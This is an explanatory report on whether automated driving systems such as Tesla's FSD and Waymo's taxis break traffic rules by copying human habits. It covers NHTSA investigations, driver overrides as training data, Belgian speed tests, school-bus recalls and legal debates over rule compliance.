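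This explanation would also have excused rolling stops. A driver in 2021 had to enable the function, saw an on-screen warning that the car might roll, and approached slowly enough to have time to brake. NHTSA pressed Tesla about the function anyway. The agency therefore either gave the driver's consent more weight in 2025 than in 2022 or saw some other difference between the cases.

The wording of the two settings may have affected how easily NHTSA could identify a violation. Tesla's description of Assertive mentioned rolling stops, which are illegal at any speed, so NHTSA could identify the violation by reading the screen. The release notes for Mad Max described "higher speeds" than Hurry, which did not necessarily mean speeding. NHTSA would have needed to find out how fast the cars went, on which roads, and whether the profile was responsible.

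Ordinary cruise control also lets drivers speed. It will hold 80 mph in a 65 mph zone if the driver sets it to 80, and people generally blame the driver. This comparison fits the old speed offset, where the driver chose the number, fairly well, but it fits a profile less well. A driver who picks Standard hasn't asked for 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

Jalopnik hinted at a political explanation, noting that Musk had led the government cost-cutting effort that reduced NHTSA's staff. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA announced that it was laying off 4 percent of its employees but said the layoffs would not affect its Tesla investigations. The timing makes people suspicious but isn't evidence that anyone protected Mad Max.

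The most likely explanation is the less explicit wording combined with the general tolerance of speeding. NHTSA's reminder that the driver is responsible is correct about who gets the ticket, but it doesn't settle whether the vehicle has a safety defect. The rolling-stop recall shows that a manufacturer may have to fix a defect even when the driver is legally responsible for supervising the car.

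### What has NHTSA done since?

NHTSA's later requests have focused on other violations. In a letter to Tesla dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) defined the alleged defect as FSD responding to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings" in ways that may break the law or without adequate warning to the driver. Its examples are running red lights, driving the wrong way, using the wrong lane and violations at railroad crossings. Speeding is not listed, though the definition could cover it because speed limits are posted on signs.

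Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February. The agency has also stepped up a separate FSD investigation into glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras' view.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The review involves about 1,000 vehicles, and the agency lists no crashes. So far, NHTSA is only deciding whether to grant the petition and investigate.

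That petition may be a harder test of NHTSA's reasoning than Mad Max was. A robotaxi has no driver to choose a profile or take responsibility for the speed, so the agency would have to judge only the software's behavior.

In privately owned cars, the argument that the driver is responsible depends on the driver paying attention. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA on safety, warned in 2023 that people were becoming negligent in automated cars. "They are letting the cars speed", she said, adding that some people were getting into serious crashes (Fortune, 2023).

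Tesla has since made its monitoring of drivers' attention less strict in "higher-speed driver profiles", according to the version 15 release notes reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out "GTA-Style" Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026). Tesla may have wanted to reduce annoying alerts, but higher speeds give drivers less time to correct a mistake, which is, if anything, a reason for stricter monitoring.

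### What would a car learn from overrides?

A driver chooses a profile before the trip to set how the car should drive, and overrides the car in response to something it has just done. Overrides are attractive as training data because they mark the moments when a driver was dissatisfied, so nobody has to watch hours of uneventful driving to find them.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 cars make full, lawful stops at quiet intersections. In 100 of them, the driver presses the accelerator because the wait feels too long. In one, a cyclist appears as the car sets off, and the driver brakes. The other 899 drivers do nothing.

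If a learning system counts every override as one mistake, 100 overrides push it to make the car leave sooner and only one pushes it to make the car more careful. It can eliminate most of the overrides by shortening the stop, and eventually by rolling through. This can happen even if the 100 drivers were only impatient and none of them asked for an illegal maneuver.

Engineers can make the braking count for more. Let one braking override count as much as *W* presses of the accelerator. Suppose that a car that rolls gets no accelerator presses, but drivers brake *b* times per 1,000 passes. The total penalties for the two ways of driving are then:

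$$C_{\text{stop}} = 100 + W \qquad\qquad C_{\text{roll}} = bW$$

Stopping has the lower penalty only if rolling makes drivers brake more often (*b* is greater than 1) and the weight is large enough:

$$W > \frac{100}{b-1}$$

If rolling leads to one extra braking override per 1,000 passes, *b* is 2 and each braking override has to carry more than 100 times the weight of an accelerator press. If it leads to one extra per 10,000 passes, *b* is 1.1 and the weight has to exceed 1,000. If rolling leads to no extra braking overrides, no weight is large enough.

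That last case may be close to what happens on quiet streets. A driver who would have rolled through the intersection anyway has little reason to brake when the car does it. The danger is that, on rare occasions, both the car and the driver will miss someone, and nobody will brake in time to create a warning in the data.

It is hard to know why the 899 drivers did nothing. Some may have liked the full stop, and others may not have been paying attention. Many of them probably wouldn't have overridden a rolling stop either. A system that only tries to reduce overrides can't distinguish approval from indifference, and it gets no feedback from pedestrians, who can't override the car.

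Dissatisfied drivers can also disappear from the data. Lambert says he uses FSD less and less off the highway because it drives too fast on other roads. If other cautious drivers do the same, the overrides Tesla can collect on city streets will increasingly come from people who don't mind the speed.

An override may not reflect a considered preference. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The driver said he had passed out. Any sensible filter would reject that recording as an example of good driving, but it would have more trouble with recordings of 100 drivers showing ordinary impatience at a stop sign.

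### How does Tesla use overrides?

Tesla has used driver overrides in development, since its 2022 planner scored paths partly by how likely the driver was to take over. But Tesla has not published how its current end-to-end training treats a press of the accelerator, or how much more weight it gives to a press of the brake.

Tesla's advertising for version 15 suggests that the company doesn't regard all overrides as equal. It claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". But *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* points out that Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or explained what it is comparing version 15 with.

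If "critical" covers only interventions that prevent a likely crash, the 100 accelerator presses in the example wouldn't count. That would remove the reward for rolling through stop signs, but it would create a reward for stopping only if critical interventions were more common when the car rolled.

IT之家 describes a change in Tesla's strategy, from reducing interventions to training FSD to suit the people in the car. The two aims may overlap a lot. The site says drivers often take over because the speed is wrong, so a network that learned each driver's preferred speed would also reduce interventions. Fewer interventions would not make the car more lawful if the driver preferred to exceed the speed limit.

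### The speed camera a car remembers

Tesla began sending version 15 to early-access customers on 21 November 2026, and Musk planned a wide release in December. One of its new functions, Speed Camera Slowdown, shows how an override can change a car's behavior without retraining.

FSD can slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. "Canceling twice at the same camera saves that location, preventing future slowdowns there," according to the release notes. The driver can later delete the saved camera through a menu.

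This is a remembered preference. The car appears to add one location to a list and check the list the next time it detects a camera. The driving network's parameters don't have to change, and the car still slows down for other cameras. Engineers evidently chose the rule, including the number two, and they could change that number to five or remove the rule, much as they removed the rolling-stop function.

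If Tesla instead collected thousands of these cancellations and trained the network to imitate them, the network might learn to ignore speed cameras in general, including cameras its customers had never passed. It might also become less likely to slow down in similar places without cameras. Drivers could not undo these changes by deleting an entry from a menu.

Tesla hasn't said whether it will use the cancellations as training data. Version 15 already learns from individual customers and from the fleet for other purposes. It uses a customer's own parking history to help choose a space, and a network trained on the fleet's routes to help with navigation. Nedelea explains in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that this network initially handles the start and end of a trip, and that Tesla plans to extend it to the whole route. If many drivers take an illegal shortcut,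 the navigation network, unlike the parking feature, could spread it to other cars unless Tesla filters it out.

A driver may have a good reason to cancel a slowdown, such as a camera that faces the other way or a car that braked when it was already under the limit. But the rule applies whatever the reason, so a driver who just wants to speed past the camera gets the same result.

The function resembles a bad human habit even when nobody cancels it. A car that kept to the speed limit would rarely need to slow down for a camera. Drivers who brake at a camera and then speed up again are avoiding a fine. A car that does the same obeys the law only where someone is likely to enforce it.

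The function could also cause legal trouble abroad. Tesla Mag, a French site, notes that France bans drivers from having or using devices that detect speed checks or warn of their location. The penalties include a fine and the loss of six licence points. Version 15 is available only in the United States, and Tesla hasn't said how it would adapt the function for France.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

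Tesla's plan to fit FSD to each driver assumes that the company can work out what the driver wants. An obvious method is to copy how that person drives, but people may not want a car that drives like them.

In a small simulator study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), people first drove themselves and later rode in simulated automated cars with different driving styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively than that.

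If this holds on real roads, a car that faithfully copied its owner's driving would often be too aggressive for that owner. People may accept a short gap or a late brake when they are driving and know what they are about to do, but dislike the same maneuver as passengers.

The finding calls for some caution because nobody in a simulator is late for work or has an impatient driver behind them, and those pressures may be what makes people press the accelerator at a stop sign. Preferring defensive driving also doesn't necessarily mean wanting the car to obey the law. The preferred style varied with the driving situation, so someone might want a large gap on the highway and still want to leave an empty intersection quickly.

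One advantage of profiles and overrides over recordings of a person's own driving is that they record how people react when the car is driving. Customers who roll through stop signs themselves might be content to let the car stop. Tesla could find out by giving a random sample of customers slightly longer or shorter lawful stops and asking them afterwards which they preferred. This would measure what they want better than counting how often they pressed the accelerator.

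## Do today's systems still break traffic rules, and is human data to blame?

Automated cars still break traffic rules. Drivers have reported Teslas running red lights and entering oncoming lanes, and road testers in Belgium have recorded one speeding. Waymo's driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses. Copied human habits may explain some of the speeding, but are a poor explanation for most of the other violations.

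### How to recognise a copied habit

A car may break a rule because its network copied drivers who break it. It may also have misread a sign, relied on a wrong map or followed a badly designed instruction. The fix depends on the cause. More clips of careful drivers may help if the car has learned to ignore the speed limit, but if the map has the wrong limit, the map needs to be corrected.

Outsiders can rarely trace a violation to its cause, but three questions help:

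1. Do many people break this rule in the same situation? A network is unlikely to pick up a habit that few drivers have.
2. Had the car read the sign or signal correctly? Most people who roll through a stop sign know it is there.
3. Does the violation vary with local custom or the driving profile? A car that learned from people should drive differently where people drive differently.

Perception and map errors, by contrast, should cluster at particular places or in poor visibility, and they should include violations that people rarely commit on purpose.

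This test can't distinguish a habit that a network learned from one that engineers wrote. Tesla's original rolling stop would have met all three criteria, because most drivers roll, the software had to recognise the all-way stop first, and the profile controlled the feature from 2021. The test can also miss harm from human data, because a network that learns a misleading clue from recorded driving may break rules in ways none of the recorded drivers did.

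### What NHTSA found in 2025

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by FSD. It covers every Tesla equipped with the software, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured a total of 23 people, and the agency knew of no deaths.

NHTSA drew on complaints, media reports and the crash reports that carmakers must file if a driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact. It sorted the incidents by type of violation:

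| What FSD allegedly did | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, didn't stop fully or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers happen to add up to 58, but some complaints described more than one failure, so the categories overlap.

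The red-light crashes don't look like habits copied from human drivers. In all six, the Tesla entered the intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes injured people. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped completely before setting off again, whereas people who stop at a red light usually wait for it to turn green. Some drivers also complained that FSD had displayed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error.

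Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. If FSD had learned from its customers to run red lights, it should have run them in many towns. Repeated failures in one place suggest a local cause, such as a confusing arrangement of signals or a map error. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but did not explain what the company had changed.

Human data could still have contributed. Suppose a Tesla is waiting at a red light to go straight, and the cars in the turning lane beside it get a green arrow. In many recordings, cars in neighbouring lanes set off together, so a network might learn to move when its neighbours do. It would then run the red light without copying any driver who ran one. Nobody outside Tesla can check whether this happened.

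Complaints that FSD "failed to stop fully" at a red light fit the copying explanation better, because many drivers don't stop before turning right on red. But NHTSA did not separate these complaints from the others.

Only some of the lane violations resemble things people do on purpose. Drivers sometimes go straight from a turn-only lane to skip a queue, or cross a double yellow line to get around an obstacle, but hardly anyone deliberately turns into a road past wrong-way signs.

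NHTSA's evidence is also likely to miss copied habits. A driver who rolls through stop signs has little reason to complain when the car does the same, and a slow roll through an empty intersection rarely leads to a crash report. A sudden swerve into oncoming traffic is much more likely to reach the agency. PE25012 is therefore good evidence that FSD makes mistakes most people don't make, but it can't show that copied habits are rare.

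### Where the investigation stands

By December 2025, NHTSA knew of 80 reports (62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media), according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens*. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) compared the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, which makes the increase look small. Complaints alone had risen from 44 to 62.

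In January, Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (2026) reported a much larger number, 8,313 "potential traffic violations" that Tesla had to review. Tesla had found these records through a keyword search and said that many had nothing to do with a violation. It could check about 300 a day, so the review would take about 28 working days.

On 4 March 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to produce some of the remaining documents. The agency does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

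NHTSA's separate investigation into poor visibility (EA26002) has covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles since the agency upgraded it in March 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It examines whether FSD detects that its view is impaired and warns the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA also knows of incidents in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. These perception failures provide no evidence that FSD copies drivers' bad habits.

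### Speeding in Brussels

The strongest recent evidence on speeding comes from Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. It tested FSD over about 400 kilometres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The tests ran from the afternoon of 20 July to the morning of 22 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*.

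The group published its main results in Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). Further details are in Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, including results for free-flowing traffic, with no vehicle ahead and no red light:

| Type of road | Share of stretches where FSD exceeded the limit | Average speed on those stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | 55% | 44 km/h |
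| 30 km/h zones, free-flowing traffic | 59% | About 46 km/h |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | 42% | 26 km/h |

The speeding matters because these zones are meant to protect pedestrians. According to Johanna.be, which cites the World Health Organization, a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

The sample is small, and the group has a cause to promote, but it also reported results in Tesla's favour. It found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them.

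The testers used the standard mode and switched off the speed offset, so an aggressive profile such as Mad Max wasn't responsible. Unclear signs are also an unlikely explanation, because a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign-recognition system drove the same stretches and read every sign correctly.

The Tesla also often read the signs correctly. It displayed the 30 km/h limit, but a few seconds later, without passing another sign, it switched to 50 km/h and adjusted its speed to match. The screen showed the wrong limit on about 90 percent of the 30 km/h stretches, according to Autoblog.nl.

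FSD appears to have replaced a correct limit with a wrong one. Even when it was speeding, it averaged 44 km/h, below the 50 km/h shown on the screen, so it seems to have been following the wrong limit much of the time. This differs from an ordinary speeding habit, where the driver knows the limit is 30 km/h and exceeds it anyway.

An out-of-date map or a failure to interpret zone signs correctly could cause this. These signs stand at the entrance to a zone and apply to every street until the zone ends. Software that stopped applying the sign after a short distance and reverted to a general limit of 50 would behave in much the same way.

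The wrong limit doesn't explain everything, though. If the screen was wrong on 90 percent of the stretches and the car was speeding on 55 percent, there must have been a wrong limit without speeding on at least

$$90\% - 55\% = 35\%$$

of them. Traffic must have held the car back on some of these. But even when traffic was flowing freely, the car kept to the real limit on 41 percent of the stretches, so something else probably affected its speed as well, such as the width of the street.

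Tesla's network may choose a speed partly from what the street looks like, whatever limit the screen shows, because it has learned from human driving data how fast people drive on similar streets. If people usually speed on those streets, the car would too.

In September 2026, Tesla defended FSD with a study, claiming that cars using it match the speed of surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively. If that traffic is speeding, a car that matches it also breaks the law. But engineers could have designed FSD to keep up with traffic, so a match wouldn't prove that the network had learned speeding from human drivers.

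Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the tests in every profile, measuring other cars' speeds on the same streets, and comparing stretches where the screen showed the right limit with similar stretches where it didn't. If the car sped only where the displayed limit was wrong, the map or the zone logic would be the likely cause. If it also sped where the limit was right, and its speed followed that of local drivers, copying would be more plausible.

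### Passing cyclists where the law forbids it

Belgium has cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and cars may not overtake cyclists. FSD did not recognise the correct limit on any of the cycle streets in the test, and it repeatedly tried to pass cyclists, so the human driver had to intervene.

Overtaking a cyclist is common and legal on most other roads. A network trained mainly on those roads would have many examples of drivers passing cyclists safely, but perhaps few from streets where passing is banned. FSD could have learned a lawful habit and applied it where it is illegal. The problem would then lie in the human data, even though the recorded drivers had done nothing wrong.

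FSD apparently didn't distinguish cycle streets from other streets. If Belgian drivers do, a system that had adapted to local custom should have done so too. FSD's lack of the rule explains this better than imitation of Belgian drivers who break it.

The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, defended it as "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". More recordings of human driving could help on cycle streets, provided the drivers in them obey the ban. They would do little to reduce the speeding if it is caused by the map or the way the system handles zone signs. If local drivers speed in these zones, their recordings could make it worse.

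### Robotaxis near schools

The petition about Tesla's robotaxis offers much less evidence. NHTSA received it on 23 September 2026 and listed four incidents when it opened its review in October: one complaint and three social media reports. NHTSA has until around 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

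Speeding is common among human drivers, so a system could have copied it from them. But school zones are also easy to get wrong, because the lower limit often applies only at certain times or while lights are flashing. A car can read the number on the sign correctly and still fail to detect that the limit is in force.

One way to tell would be to record the same car when the school zone is active and when it isn't. If the usual limit is 35 mph and the school limit is 20, a car that drives at 35 both times has probably failed to recognise that the zone is active. A car that slows from 35 to 26 has responded to the zone but is still speeding, as an impatient driver might. A few clips of active zones aren't enough because they don't show how fast the car drives when the zone is inactive.

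### The fatal crash in Buena Vista

On 6 July 2025, a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey. It hit a Honda Civic that was turning left and killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field. The Tesla's driver and three passengers were hurt.

Local news reports of the crash didn't mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In that report, Tesla listed the status of its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted parts of the report, and the public record doesn't establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot.

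The distinction matters because basic Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed but isn't designed to stop at stop signs. If Autopilot was on, the car may have driven past the sign because only the driver was responsible for stopping. If FSD was on, it may have missed the sign, misjudged the Civic or failed in some other way. Knowing which system was on also doesn't show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

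NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months later, so it hadn't included this crash among its FSD cases. That is a slight reason to suspect Autopilot, but the agency may not have connected the crash with FSD yet.

The crash also doesn't resemble an ordinary rolling stop. The Tesla's speed isn't public, but the death and the injuries to four people in the Tesla suggest it was going much faster than 5 mph. People who roll through stop signs mostly slow down, and are more careful when another vehicle is near. Citing this crash as the deadly result of a copied rolling stop would be wrong without evidence about the system, the speed and what the software detected.

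Other cases have the same problem. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on further deaths for which the federal records are redacted. The fact that a system was engaged is a reason to investigate it, but doesn't establish why the car crashed.

### Why did Waymo's cars pass school buses?

Waymo's taxis have no driver on board and no customer who can press the accelerator, but they repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi stopped beside a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around its front and along its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation the following month.

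The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles from the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). One allegedly happened while a student who had just passed in front of the Waymo was still crossing the road.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, when a car had correctly yielded to a school bus, its software could infer that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to get out of the way.

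Waymo traced the change in how its cars behaved around stopped school buses to a software release, not to local custom or a driving profile, and described a designed priority that overrode the duty to wait. Passing the buses could look like a copied habit because human drivers do it too and Waymo's cars had often recognised that they should yield. The new prediction method may have used recordings of human traffic, but that is different from learning to pass buses by watching drivers do it.

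Waymo's explanation is detailed, but it comes from the company responsible and may not cover every case. Atlanta's schools had reported six incidents since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Any incidents before the August release must have had another cause.

The remedy made the cars stay stopped for a school bus even if they seemed to be in another vehicle's way. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. That comparison has no bearing on whether the cars learned the faulty behavior from people.

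On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The violations had therefore continued, but the cars hadn't necessarily got worse, because NHTSA had about a year of incidents from after the remedy and only a few months from before it. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

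At least one later violation had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

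The Waymo stopped for the bus and set off again only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. If Waymo had trained its cars to copy drivers like these, the car might never have stopped.

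## Should an automated car ever drive as people do instead of as the law says?

Copying the five drivers who passed the Austin school bus would clearly have been wrong. Stop signs and speed limits are harder cases, because most drivers break those rules slightly and expect others to do the same. A car that obeys them exactly may surprise the people around it, which can be dangerous.

### The case for fitting in

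The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's test cars couldn't get through a four-way stop in 2009. The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

Google also let its cars speed a little. Dmitri Dolgov, then the project's lead software engineer, told Reuters in 2014 that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding, because driving more slowly could be dangerous.

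Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, made its taxis more assertive in 2025. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, told The Wall Street Journal that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because very passive cars could disrupt traffic. That September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Public accounts don't establish whether the new driving style contributed to the U-turn.

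Tesla makes a similar argument in Europe. It told Finland's transport agency that a car that kept strictly to the speed limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers ignore the limit, according to Traficom (2026). After FSD got him a speeding ticket, Fred Lambert wrote in Electrek that "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" while everyone else does 60.

Another argument for driving as people do is that it could make them more willing to use the software. In *Article 39*, its published case for European approval, Tesla says that current rules limit usability and comfort so much that people won't adopt a system that would make the roads safer. If a car's strict obedience to the law irritates its owner into switching the software off, and the owner drives worse than the software did, that obedience could lead to more deaths. This is probably the best argument for human norms,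 because it doesn't depend on speeding or rolling through stop signs being safe in itself.

### Assertive driving can be lawful

Google's car handled four-way stops without breaking the law. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2011 that the car yielded according to the rules, but if other drivers didn't yield in return, it moved forward a little to show that it was about to go. A car can do this after it has stopped completely and its turn has come.

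Much of the assertive driving people want from an automated car is legal, such as setting off promptly when a light turns green or merging without waiting for a very large gap. The 2009 test shows that an automated car has to communicate with drivers who break the rules, but it doesn't show that the car has to break them too.

Speed is different, because a car can't match traffic doing 60 in a 50 zone without speeding. The argument for matching traffic depends on whether keeping to the limit is dangerous.

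### Is it dangerous to be the slow car?

The classic evidence that keeping up with traffic is safer comes from David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways. He found that cars travelling much slower or much faster than average were in more crashes. Later researchers pointed out that many of the slow cars may have been slowing down to turn. If so, their low speed was a sign of a risky manoeuvre, and keeping up with traffic on a straight road wouldn't have helped them.

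Craig Kloeden and colleagues avoided much of this problem in Adelaide, Australia, in 1997 by studying cars that had been travelling freely on roads with a 60 km/h limit. The risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit. They found no statistically significant difference in risk for cars travelling below it. These results poorly support the claim that a car should speed for safety, although the researchers didn't test the risk to a single car obeying the limit among speeding ones.

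A driver approaching a slightly slower car also has plenty of time to react. If one car travels at 60 km/h and the car ahead at 50, the gap closes at about 2.8 metres per second, so a 50-metre gap would take 18 seconds to disappear. The driver may still take a risk to overtake, which is a more plausible danger than running into the back of the slower car.

Rear-end crashes are a concern for automated cars. In 2017, Francesca Favarò and colleagues reviewed 26 crash reports from California's test fleets and found that more than half were rear-end collisions, in which another driver usually hit the automated car. Unexpected braking may have contributed. But rear-end crashes are common in city traffic anyway, and such reports don't show how often the same drivers would have hit an ordinary car that stopped in the same place.

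At a stop sign, the driver behind an automated car has to stop at the line too. If that driver expects the car to roll through and it stops, a collision is possible, but probably at low speed. The automated car can reduce the risk by braking early and smoothly, so the driver behind can see it is going to stop. A pause of several seconds at an empty intersection is harder to defend, but the law doesn't generally require one.

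### The empty intersection

The argument about traffic flow does little to justify Tesla's rolling-stop feature. The car rolled only when it detected no relevant moving cars nearby, so there were usually no other drivers to accommodate.

Musk defended the feature with a separate argument, that rolling was safe when the way was clear. Rolling gives the customer a slightly quicker, smoother trip, but any extra danger falls partly on pedestrians or cyclists the software has missed, who gain nothing from the time saved. This objection isn't conclusive, because people accept small risks to others for convenience whenever they drive. But the company should have to show that the risk is very small, and Tesla never published the data.

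### When a million cars share a habit

A company that lets its software exceed the speed limit makes that choice for its whole fleet, while a speeding driver makes it for one car on one trip. If the fleet is large enough, it changes the traffic it is supposed to fit into.

A simple model shows how. Suppose people drive at an average speed *h*, and a share *f* of all cars are automated. If the automated cars keep to the limit *L*, and nobody else reacts to them, the average speed of traffic *m* is:

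$$m = (1-f)h + fL$$

With people driving at 60 km/h in a 50 zone, the average falls to 58 km/h when a fifth of the cars are automated.

Now suppose that each automated car instead drives at the traffic average plus a small difference *d*. The automated cars are part of that average, so they also respond to one another, and it settles at:

$$m = h + \frac{f}{1-f}\,d$$

If the cars match traffic exactly, *d* is zero and the average stays at 60 km/h however many of them there are, so the human habit persists even when few humans are driving. If the cars tend to go 2 km/h faster than average, traffic speeds up to 62 km/h when half the cars are automated and 68 km/h when 80 percent are. If they tend to go 2 km/h slower, traffic slows to 58 and 52 km/h.

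Tesla has some evidence about the size of *d*. It examined 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. Tesla reports that in 98 percent of "high-speed cases" the car drove at or below the median speed of surrounding traffic, which suggests that its fleet wouldn't raise traffic speeds.

To support the safety argument, though, Tesla would need to compare cars that match the speed of traffic with cars that keep to the speed limit on the same roads.

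The model also leaves out the effect of lawful cars on everyone else. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car driving at 50 keeps the cars behind it at 50. This would benefit people crossing the street, though the drivers behind may call it disruption.

### Three positions on breaking the rules

Under strict compliance, engineers would never let the car plan an illegal manoeuvre. This rule is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it can leave the car stuck. If a broken-down truck blocks the lane beside a double yellow line, the car may have to wait behind it for hours unless the local law makes an exception for obstructions.

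Other writers would allow exceptions for safety. Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, then both at Stanford University, discussed this kind of blocked lane in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They considered which rules engineers should treat as constraints, which the planner can't break, and which as costs, which it weighs against other goals. Treating a rule as a cost lets the car get past the truck. But if the cost assigned to crossing a stop line is low enough, the planner will cross the line to save two seconds.

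Nick Reed, Tania Leiman and colleagues went further in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021), using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They argued that existing traffic rules don't suit automated cars and that a separate rulebook would be inappropriate. Instead, they proposed that public bodies, with input from citizens, define "ethical goal functions" specifying how developers should weigh different harms. A car could then break a rule to reduce the overall risk, but its manufacturer couldn't choose the weights.

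An exception for keeping up with traffic would be much broader than one for obstructions. It would let a car speed because others are speeding, as Google's did, even if nothing on the road made speeding safer at that moment. Obstructions are rare and anyone can see them in a recording afterwards, but speeding traffic is so common that an exception for it could cover most of the situations in which the speed limit is meant to apply.

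In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, edge through a crowd of pedestrians, or exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police already accept. Those tolerances exist partly because speedometers and drivers are imprecise. A computer can hold a speed much more steadily than a person, so there is less reason to give it the same leeway.

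Following the Commissions' work, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which says the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average driving. A network that reproduced ordinary British driving, including its speeding, could match most people on the road and still fail to meet it.

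The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This allows for occasional mistakes, but it would be strange to read it as letting a manufacturer design a car to commit infractions regularly. The British test doesn't cover systems that a driver has to supervise, such as FSD, so it doesn't settle what Tesla may sell to its customers.

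### Europe's dispute over Tesla's speed

European regulators have had to decide this question. Companies need approval before they can sell driver-assistance software in Europe, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave FSD provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It used a procedure for new technology that doesn't meet existing rules. Under that procedure, the manufacturer has to show that the technology is at least as safe as technology that does meet them. Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch decision or wait for a vote by all 27 members.

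Two functions caused most of the argument about speed. Speed Offset let the driver set the car's maximum speed up to 50 percent above the detected speed limit. The car didn't necessarily drive that fast, because it still adapted to the situation. Contextual Max Speed lets the car set its own maximum based on its surroundings, including other traffic. Traficom describes this function as a response to an uncertain or inaccurate speed limit, but Tesla's exemption request also covers driving at a speed appropriate for traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

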